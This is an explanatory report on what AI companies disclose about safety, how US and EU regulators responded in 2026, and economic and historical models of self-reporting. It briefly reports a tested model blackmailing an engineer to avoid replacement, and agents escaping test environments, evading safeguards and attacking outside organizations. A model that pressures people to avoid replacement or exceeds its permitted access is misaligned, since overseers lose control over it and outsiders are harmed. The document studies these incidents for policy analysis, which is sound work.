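# Safety disclosures by AI companies and government action against them

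## What do AI companies disclose, and what can governments do about it?

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies warned within hours of each other that their technology could pass beyond human control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wanted the US government to have the power to halt the development of advanced models for safety reasons, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. When companies publish such warnings, or evidence of danger in their own products, do governments act on them?

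AI companies release a good deal of unflattering information about themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish results of tests for dangerous abilities, describe accidents and sometimes announce that they are holding a model back. Self-disclosure means that a company itself releases information about risks or failures of its AI systems, whether to the public or to an authority. Regulatory action means any formal step a public authority takes towards a company, from a letter with questions to a binding rule.

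By the end of November 2026, AI companies had disclosed a good deal about safety, but governments had taken less action. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the eleven weeks since an earlier appeal by Amodei had brought no new laws and "no real enforcement". They were right about the laws but too harsh about enforcement, because agencies in both Washington and Brussels had by then sent AI companies legally binding demands for information. The demands came after Anthropic and OpenAI had reported serious incidents, but the timing alone does not show that the reports prompted them.

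### What companies disclose

The least specific kind of self-disclosure is the general warning, a statement by a company or its leaders that AI may cause serious harm. For example, Altman and Brockman wrote in their essay that even with well-designed AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Such a warning may influence voters and legislators, but it identifies no model, event or victim for an investigator to look into.

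Developers publish a system card with a new model, setting out its test results, risks and safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged test in which the model read company emails and learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer, and in one version of the test it did so in 84% of runs. System cards mostly cover how a model behaves in tests, and the developer usually chooses the tests.

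An incident report describes a specific event in which a system caused harm or acted without authorization. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Enforcement agencies can use such reports more readily than other disclosures because they include victims and dates, and may describe a breach of the law.

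Companies also announce pauses and delays. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would move the pre-training of its next model (the long first stage, in which it learns from very large amounts of data) from November to January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI's pause in September, by contrast, followed an incident in which an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company to say whether a pause is a precaution or a reaction to a failure.

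Finally, a company can share information only with the authorities. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organizations. The company coordinated with authorities while it investigated, and told the public in November. Outsiders learn of such private notices late or not at all. Any public list of disclosures is therefore incomplete, and a government action with no apparent cause may have begun with a private notice.

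One company can issue several kinds of disclosure on the same day. On 30 November, along with its warning and its delay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Companies would normally report such a finding in a system card, but system cards accompany released models. VandeHei and Allen report that experts noted the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

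The companies chose to make all these disclosures, but the law can also compel them to release the same sort of information. Regulators can issue binding demands, and a company's answer to one is not evidence of candour. Some laws also require developers to report regularly or after an incident.

Some safety problems become public through a victim or a reporter before the company discloses them. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion in July 2026, some days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In late November, the news site Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, confirmed part of that account in his essay. In the same week, he rejected another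 Axios report, about a debate over eventually handing some decisions to superintelligent systems, and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Accounts from inside a company can be early and correct, but the company may also dispute them. A company that confirms what a victim or reporter has already made public adds detail and authority, but it can't take credit for alerting the government.

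### What governments can do

The table lists forms of regulatory action from mildest to strongest. The order is approximate, because a demand for documents is often part of an investigation, and an order to withdraw a product may cost a company more than a fine.

| Form of action | Who can take it in the United States | Who can take it in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies; committees of Congress; state attorneys general | European Commission, through its AI Office; national authorities |
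| Investigation | The same bodies | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other AI systems |
| Order | FTC, after an administrative case; Commerce Department, for exports; courts | European Commission; national authorities |
| Lawsuit | FTC, Justice Department, state attorneys general | The Commission needs none to impose a fine; the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts |
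| Fine | Mostly courts, at the request of an agency or state; some agencies directly | European Commission, up to 3% of yearly sales for general-purpose models; national authorities |
| Statute | Congress and the president; state legislatures and governors | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission |

In the United States, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has been the most visible federal agency in this field. According to a memo on its enforcement authority (FTC, 2025), it can order a company to file written answers about its business and practices, even for a study with no enforcement purpose. In a consumer protection case, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which comes before any lawsuit and can require documents, testimony, written reports or answers to questions. The FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October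 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC's consumer protection staff may use only civil investigative demands, though press reports called them subpoenas. A company can petition the agency to narrow or cancel a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

Several steps separate such a demand from a penalty. The FTC must first have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. It can then issue a complaint, which the company may settle without admitting liability or contest before an administrative law judge. A final order generally binds the company 60 days after the FTC serves it, and if the company violates the order, a federal court can assess a civil penalty. The FTC can also go straight to court for an injunction. If it believes a practice is widespread,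 it can hold informal hearings and then write a rule covering a whole industry.

The European route is shorter because the Commission sets the fine itself, whereas the FTC would have to persuade a judge. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to be transparent and control risks, and the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The Office starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, it may evaluate the model itself, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. After that, the Commission can request measures, which may include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market.

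News coverage tends to blur these steps. In October 2026, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the AI Office's requests as the opening of an investigation. Some weeks later, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of the year. A Commission spokesperson answered that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The difference matters when judging what a disclosure led to, because two letters with questions are a much smaller consequence than a formal case.

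### How a disclosure and an action can be connected

When a government acts after a company discloses something, the disclosure and the action can be related in five ways, and more than one can apply at once.

- The disclosure triggered the action. Without it the authority would not have acted, or would have acted much later.
- The disclosure supplied evidence to an authority that was already at work or would have started anyway.
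- The disclosure shaped the content of a rule, for example because legislators copied a practice that the company had described.
- The disclosure put off a rule, because officials concluded that the companies were dealing with the problem themselves.
- The disclosure only came first, and the action had other causes.

When a government acts against a company that has recently disclosed safety incidents, the disclosures may not be the reason. In October 2026, within a day or so of the FTC's demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports the suit alongside the FTC's inquiry into runaway agents. But a headline carried in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says the suit is about ChatGPT's effects on young people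 and on mental health. If so, OpenAI's incident reports from that summer probably had little to do with it.

A company's influence on the content of rules shows in how closely they match its proposals. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Later that month leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended similar steps across the industry. The timing and the similarity both suggest that his proposal influenced the accord, although he is not a neutral source and the accord is not binding.

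The same accord could also have delayed a rule, since the companies promised to police themselves and Congress passed nothing in the next two months. But President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, so there may have been no rule to delay. An official citing the companies' promises as a reason not to legislate would be good evidence that the accord caused a delay.

For the other relations, three pieces of evidence matter most. The most direct is whether the authority cites the disclosure. Punto Informatico reports that on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, spoke to a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That is good evidence that the incidents mattered to her, but weaker evidence that the companies' reports did, because Hugging Face had made its own case public.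 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, adds a more telling detail. It reports that the AI Office sent its requests after judging that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. If that is correct, the Office had read the disclosures, and their gaps were a reason to demand more.

The next question is whether the authority's investigation began before the disclosure. If it did, the disclosure cannot have caused it, though it may still have supplied evidence for it. The order is often hard to establish because FTC investigations are ordinarily not public, and an inquiry may have begun before it became known. CBS News dates the start of the FTC's inquiry to "this summer", while *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says only that it began earlier in the year. OpenAI disclosed its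 part in the Hugging Face attack in July, so the inquiry could well be a response to that disclosure if it opened in August, but not if it opened in June.

The dates of the European Commission's actions are also uncertain, but this matters less because both reported dates fall after OpenAI's disclosure. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the AI Office's first formal requests, including those on safety and security, on 29 August, whereas Bloomberg reports that the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October. The disclosure could therefore have prompted the Commission to act. But the Office's enforcement powers had begun on a date fixed by statute, and it used them within a month on a wide range of companies, so it would probably have written to the largest developers that autumn whatever they had published.

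The remaining evidence comes from comparing how the authority treated similar companies that stayed silent. If it treated them the same way, the disclosure made little difference. The August requests are a small example of companies drawing attention by staying silent. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. However, those companies had neglected a legal duty, unlike a company that merely keeps quiet about an accident.

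The comparison is harder to make for safety incidents. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests about incidents. This might mean that the more forthcoming companies drew more scrutiny, but it might equally mean that their incidents were worse. The Commission has not published a list of recipients that would allow a check. The ideal comparison would be with a company that had an equally serious incident and never reported it, but outsiders would not know about that incident unless a victim, journalist or employee spoke up.

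## Why would a company publish facts that count against it?

A company whose AI system fails in private can often keep quiet about it. Economists have studied the choice of whether to disclose such facts since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. They found that silence can also hurt the seller, because customers draw conclusions from it. A company may publish an unflattering fact because people would otherwise assume something worse.

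### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can tell that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he writes "at least six apples" on the box, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

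The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose AI products range in safety from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and customers pay according to how safe they expect a product to be. If all companies stay silent, customers expect the average, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 then gains by publishing its test results. The companies still silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. In Grossman's model it happens even with a single seller who will never meet the buyer again and so has the strongest reason to mislead.

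If Grossman's assumptions held for AI, governments would not need disclosure laws. A law against lying would be enough, because companies would disclose everything voluntarily.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a model of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker. He had in mind salesmen and customers, but also regulated firms and their regulators. The decision-maker assumes that any missing evidence is unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to report everything. A regulator could likewise treat every gap in a company's safety documents as a bad sign. The EU's AI Office reportedly found Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary documents insufficient but took the milder course of asking for more.

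Unravelling works only when outsiders can easily check a company's statements. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A general warning that AI may escape human control is closer to the doctor's claim, because it gives outsiders nothing to measure. Unravelling therefore can't explain why companies issue such warnings.

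Grossman argues that a seller who cannot prove quality directly can offer a warranty. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, and should distrust a seller who offers less than full coverage. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any damage its systems cause, and outsiders could take a refusal as a sign that it doubts their safety. A refusal would be weaker evidence than it is for cars, because Grossman's basic model assumes that customers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas people can misuse an AI model. A developer with a fairly safe product might still refuse to pay for what its users do.

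Milgrom also considered a reader who can take in only some of the evidence. The firm then reports as many items as the reader can absorb, choosing the most favourable. The reader knows that the unreported items are no better than the worst reported one, but not how much worse they are. System cards create a similar problem, because few readers can weigh every test in a long technical document. A developer following Milgrom's model would report only its best results. Anthropic published the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, so either it had a reason the model doesn't cover, or the result was more favourable to the company than it appears.

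### How bad results stay hidden

Disclosure usually has disadvantages for the company, which has to produce the information and have someone verify it. Competitors may also use what they learn. In AI, a detailed account of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) can also help people repeat it.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that such a cost stops the unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, gives the condition for a company that is just indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Call its safety level T. If it speaks, it receives T minus the cost of disclosure. If it stays silent, customers value it at the average of all silent companies, which lie between 0 and T and so average T/2. With a cost of 0.2:

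T − 0.2 = T/2, so T = 0.4.

Companies below 0.4 therefore stay silent. A company at 0.3 would have only 0.1 left after paying to disclose, but it gets 0.2 by staying silent. Companies between 0.4 and 0.5 publish even though their results are below average, because customers would think even less of them if they said nothing. If the cost of disclosing rose to 0.5, no company would publish.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes two of Verrecchia's findings about how favorable information must be before a firm discloses it. This threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more harm. If AI safety tests measure danger only roughly, companies can more easily withhold the results.

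Companies as a group would do better if they could all promise never to disclose. In the example, 60% of them pay 0.2 each to publish, an average cost of 0.12 per company. Customers still pay 0.5 on average, since disclosure only changes which companies get more and which get less. Smith points out that disclosure may still be worthwhile for society if others benefit from the information. A report that helps a rival avoid the same accident is worth more to the public than to the company that wrote it, which is one reason to make such reports compulsory.

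Managers also withhold information that competitors couldn't use against the firm. One explanation, from Dye (1985), *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this explanation and found that managers disclose only part of what they know, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding something.

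The threshold again comes from finding the company that is indifferent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has no test results, and that it has no way to prove this. The silent companies are then a mixture:

- Half of all companies have no results. Their average safety is 0.5.
- A further share, 0.5 × T, have results below T and are hiding them. Their average safety is T/2.

Customers value a silent company at the average of this mixture, (0.25 + 0.25T²) / (0.5 + 0.5T). The indifferent company's safety level, T, must equal that value. Rearranging gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed companies below 0.41 stay silent, and they make up about 29% of all silent companies. The rest have no result to disclose, so customers cannot treat silence as proof of a bad result.

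Companies can still withhold a good deal when there is much less doubt about whether they have information. If q is the chance that a company has no information, the same condition gives T = √q / (1 + √q). Companies below 0.24 stay silent when q is 10%, and this falls to those below 0.09 when q is 1%.

This problem is acute in AI because developers sometimes don't know what their systems have done. In the days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, an outsider could not have told whether the company was ignorant or hiding something. The disclosure models treat a company's knowledge as fixed, but a developer can choose not to run a test and then truthfully report that it has no results. If the law required the test, outsiders would know that results existed, and they could infer more from the company's silence.

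Bad news from another source can change a company's decision about whether to publish. Jung and Kwon consider investors who hear such news about a firm. If its managers then release information showing that matters are less bad than people feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. An AI company in this position may calm the public with a quick and detailed account, but the details may also show how long the company had known about the problem.

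Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that companies forecast bad earnings more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. The standard models assume that managers care only about today's share price. Smith suggests that managers may also want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit if they delay disclosing bad news. To account for the fear of lawsuits and fines, a model must include an authority that can punish the company.

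### When reporting costs less than hiding

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies people or firms that cause harm and can either report it or stay silent. A firm that reports pays a penalty r, while one that stays silent has a probability p of being caught and paying a larger penalty s. A firm that cares only about the expected penalty will report if r ≤ ps. For example, if the fine for being caught is 100 and the chance of discovery is 20%, the firm will report if the penalty for reporting is 20 or less.

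If the authority sets r equal to ps, it no longer has to search for the firms that report, and those firms pay a known amount instead of risking a large fine. Firms still take as much care to avoid causing harm, because the harm costs them 20 on average whether or not they report it. A much lower r would also bring in reports, but it would make causing harm cheaper. A safe harbour, a legal rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report, can therefore be too generous.

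AI companies have more at stake than fines. The following inequality is only an illustration that builds on Kaplow and Shavell's rule and does not appear in their article. A company reports when:

r + c ≤ p(s + c + a)

Here c is the damage to the company's reputation when the incident becomes public, and a is an extra penalty for having concealed it. The left side is the company's certain loss from reporting, and the right side is its expected loss from staying silent. The table shows how likely discovery must be for the company to report, assuming it faces no penalty for reporting (r = 0).

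| Situation | Reputational cost (c) | Ordinary penalty (s) | Concealment penalty (a) | Chance of discovery needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary penalty doubles | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Law punishes concealment | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Publicity does little damage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the starting case, the company reports only if discovery is almost certain, even though the law promises not to punish it for reporting. If it reports, it loses 10 for sure. If it stays silent, it risks losing 11, which is only slightly more, but it might lose nothing. Forgiving a small fine does little when the company mainly fears publicity. A penalty for concealment works better because it increases what the company could lose by staying silent without increasing what it loses by reporting.

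In the formula, a larger ordinary penalty would have the same effect as a concealment penalty of the same size. But a company can owe the ordinary penalty only if the incident itself broke a rule, and many AI incidents may not have. A reporting law can punish concealment even when the incident broke no rule, and other fields already have such laws. Kaplow and Shavell mention a US statute under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself.

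Reporting is less attractive to AI companies than the table suggests, for two reasons. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority leaves a firm alone once it has reported, but a report about an AI incident may start an investigation. The legal fees and management time spent on the investigation count towards r, even if the company isn't fined. Victims may also use the report in a lawsuit.

A legal duty to disclose changes the costs and benefits of disclosure, but firms still weigh them before complying. Dye (2013) models firms that must disclose important information and may have to pay damages if they don't. Their decision depends on how likely they are to be found out, how large the damages are and how important information must be before the law requires them to disclose it.

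### Disclosure as political strategy

A company can also publish to discourage legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that firms restrain themselves to keep governments from acting. Their argument depends on the cost of political campaigning. Suppose a strict rule would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 7, the rule would add only 3, which is less than the cost of campaigning. The companies avoid the strict rule, and the public gets most of its benefit without campaigning.

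A company might voluntarily publish system cards and incident reports to forestall strict regulation. This is risky because a report of danger may also persuade people that strict regulation is needed. The company would therefore do best to publish a problem together with its solution.

Some companies may want to be regulated. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure burdens competitors more. Suppose compulsory safety testing costs a leading AI company $1 per customer and its smaller rivals $3, and prices rise by $2 as a result. The leader then earns $1 more per customer, and its total profit rises if it keeps enough of its customers. A test that costs every developer the same amount burdens smaller companies more, because a large company can spread the cost over more sales. A company that wants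 such a rule for commercial reasons can strengthen the case for it by publishing warnings about danger. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulation serves the regulated firms and not the public.

Commercial and moral reasons for a rule can also support each other. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the example of laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

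Within one AI company, safety researchers may want testing rules because they fear an accident, while finance staff may notice that smaller rivals would struggle to comply. Both groups can support the same announcement in good faith. The fact that a company profits from a rule therefore doesn't prove that its warnings are insincere, and it isn't evidence for or against their truth.

### What is different about AI

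Disclosing a dangerous ability in an AI model can also advertise the model, because dangerous abilities are often valuable. A carmaker that recalls a model with faulty brakes gets no such benefit. Anthropic's announcement of a new attack on encryption worried cryptographers, but it also suggested that the company's unreleased models were very good at mathematics, which customers pay for.

Milgrom calls one piece of evidence more favourable than another if it leads people to expect a higher value of some unknown quantity, whatever they believed beforehand. By this definition, a report of a dangerous ability can be favourable evidence about a model's power and unfavourable evidence about its safety. In his simple model of a stock market, good news about future returns raises the price. Investors who care mostly about power may therefore value a company more highly after a disclosure that alarms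 other people. The c in the reporting inequality is then negative, and a company that faced no penalty for reporting would disclose even if nobody could otherwise have found out.

The company also has to consider how governments will respond to the same news. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer in which another party may take an action that harms the firm, and is more likely to do so the better the firm's news is. In some outcomes, the firm discloses only moderately good news. If the other party is a regulator, an AI company might disclose abilities that impress investors and withhold those that could lead to an order against it.

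Advertising can't explain every disclosure. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may look powerful, but if it escaped because an engineer set up the test badly, the company mainly looks careless. Companies also have safer ways to show off a model, such as benchmark scores. Delays are even harder to explain this way, because they probably cost money. Anthropic gave competitors two more months by postponing the pre-training of its next model, although outsiders can't tell how much that cost the company.

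Employees may give companies another reason to be open. Some researchers join AI companies because they take the dangers seriously, and they may leave if they think management is hiding problems. Recruits may ask about a company's safety record before accepting an offer. Employees can also talk to reporters, as the Axios story about doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic showed. A company with many worried employees is therefore more likely to have its problems exposed, and it may prefer to publish its own account first.

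Problems that harm outsiders are also more likely to be discovered. If an AI agent breaks into another organization, that organization may notice the attack and make it public, as Hugging Face did. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a worrying result in a private test or an agent that misbehaves on the company's own computers. The enforcement model therefore predicts that companies will report attacks on outsiders sooner than equally serious internal problems.

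A developer that admits outside evaluators raises the chance that anything it hides will be discovered. Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires that the audience can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", and an embedded evaluator with wide access could come close to checking it. Such an evaluator would also make it harder for a company to claim ignorance of facts it had concealed. A company with little to hide has more reason to accept this scrutiny than a company with a bad record, so offering access is some evidence of good practice, provided the evaluator is free to publish.

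### How the motives would show

Each motive leads to somewhat different behaviour, and outsiders can observe much of it.

| Motive | What the company would do | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding suspicion | Publish results that outsiders can check, above all when they know it has run the test | It publishes results worse than outsiders would have assumed from its silence |
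| Avoiding a heavier penalty | Report quickly when there are victims or witnesses; report more once the law punishes concealment | It promptly reports incidents that nobody else could have discovered |
| Forestalling rules | Publish problems together with its own solutions while legislators are debating a bill, and argue that no law is needed | It asks for binding rules stricter than its current practice |
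| Raising rivals' costs | Support rules that it already meets and that smaller or newer competitors would find expensive | It supports rules that exempt smaller competitors |
| Advertising power | Disclose impressive abilities more readily than careless mistakes, and time the news for a product launch or a search for investors | It describes embarrassing errors in as much detail as impressive abilities |
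| Keeping staff | Disclose more after employees object or leave, including problems that only insiders know about | Employees complain that management still hides serious problems |
| Preventing harm | Share details that help others protect themselves, including competitors, and warn those at risk before the public | It withholds details that others need for their defence and could use safely |

Many disclosures fit more than one row. For example, a company might call for compulsory testing to prevent harm or to burden rivals, and we would learn more from the details of the proposed rule than from the accompanying warning. A prompt report of an internal accident that had no victims and showed no impressive ability would be more revealing. Neither advertising nor fear of discovery could easily explain it, so pressure from staff or concern for the public would be more likely.

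## What do other industries show about self-reporting?

Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that firms will report their own violations if the penalty for a reported violation is low enough compared with the risk of getting caught. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies roughly these terms since 1995, and its records show what they choose to report.

### Lower penalties for polluters that report themselves

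The EPA's Audit Policy lets a company that discovers it has broken an environmental law avoid the punitive part of the fine. The company must report the violation in writing within 21 days, correct it, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. It must also have found the violation through its own systematic checks. *Looking for Trouble*, NMFRC's guide for metal finishers, explains that a company that found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions gets a 75% reduction. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy does not cover repeated violations or those that caused serious harm.

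More than 10,000 organizations have used the EPA's Audit Policy to report violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review. About 55% of the violations fell under a single law, which requires facilities to tell the authorities and the public about hazardous chemicals they store or release. Many of the companies were therefore reporting missing paperwork. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) likewise found that the typical self-reported violation was minor and more often concerned reporting than emissions.

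The exclusion of serious harm explains part of this pattern, but companies may also avoid looking for big problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that an internal investigation can make the regulator more likely to learn of a violation, for instance through a disgruntled employee. An AI company takes a similar risk when it runs a new safety test. A large number of reports is therefore weak evidence that companies are reporting their worst problems.

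Pressure from regulators seems to increase reporting. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) used data on the Audit Policy's users and found that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced one of several enforcement measures. Facilities were also more likely to report if the EPA gave them immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

By contrast, a smaller comparison, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased reporting. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. But regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the second group had probably faced more enforcement than ordinary companies. That would make any effect of enforcement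 on reporting harder to see.

Regulators also want to know whether companies that report violations behave better afterwards. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), Toffel and Short examined 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 that had reported violations with others in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the report. They then compared how the two groups changed over the following five years.

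The facilities that reported had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, than expected based on the matched facilities. That is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often. The table shows that these changes depended on a facility's record.

| Facilities that reported violations | Change in abnormal releases | Change in inspections |
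|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| No citations in the year of the report or the two years before | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one citation in that period | No clear change | No clear change |

The evidence that the two kinds of facility differed is stronger for inspections than for releases, where the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Matching also can't show whether reporting caused the improvement, since a company that had just hired a better safety manager might both report more and spill less. But a regulator deciding where to send inspectors only needs to know that a report from a company with a clean record predicts better performance. In the published version of the research, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that reporting firms complied better with the law, and concluded that these firms had earned the lighter scrutiny.

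Individual officials disagreed about what a self-report implied about a company. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat one as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A company deciding whether to report therefore can't know whether doing so will make its inspector more or less suspicious.

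The amount of immunity offered also matters. Guerrero and Innes compared state laws that protected companies' internal audits between 1989 and 2003. Limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent violations. Supervision after the report also helps. *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article about Short's research, reports that companies keep their promises to police themselves more reliably when regulators watch them than when regulators threaten them.

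### Reports that do not go to the enforcer

The EPA both receives the reports and decides on the penalties, while US aviation separates these jobs. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Some weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear of it.

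In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and controllers to report such near misses and promised not to punish most of those who did. But the FAA could suspend a pilot's licence, and many pilots did not trust it enough to report. It therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

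When a pilot sends a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, may phone to ask what happened. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form with the pilot's name and contact details and returns it to the pilot. The analysts remove other identifying details, add the account to a public database, and alert the FAA or others if a hazard looks urgent. The system has received more than two million reports, but researchers can't use them to estimate how common a problem is because reporting is voluntary.

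The protection has two parts. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the reports as evidence in enforcement cases. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
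- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. The system therefore protects people who report an error that nearly caused an accident, but not people who report an actual accident. It also mainly protects individuals. An airline that wants leniency for its own violations has to report them directly to the FAA under a separate programme.

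The evidence that the system prevents accidents is weaker than its reputation suggests. Toffel and Short quote Congress's audit office, which found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure how well the system worked overall. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. Still, people have filed enough reports to show that they will describe their own mistakes to a body that can't punish them.

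### Scientists who helped write their own rules

Pilots and polluters report breaches of existing rules, but in the early 1970s molecular biologists warned about experiments that no specific rule covered. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or untreatable infections.

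In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October.

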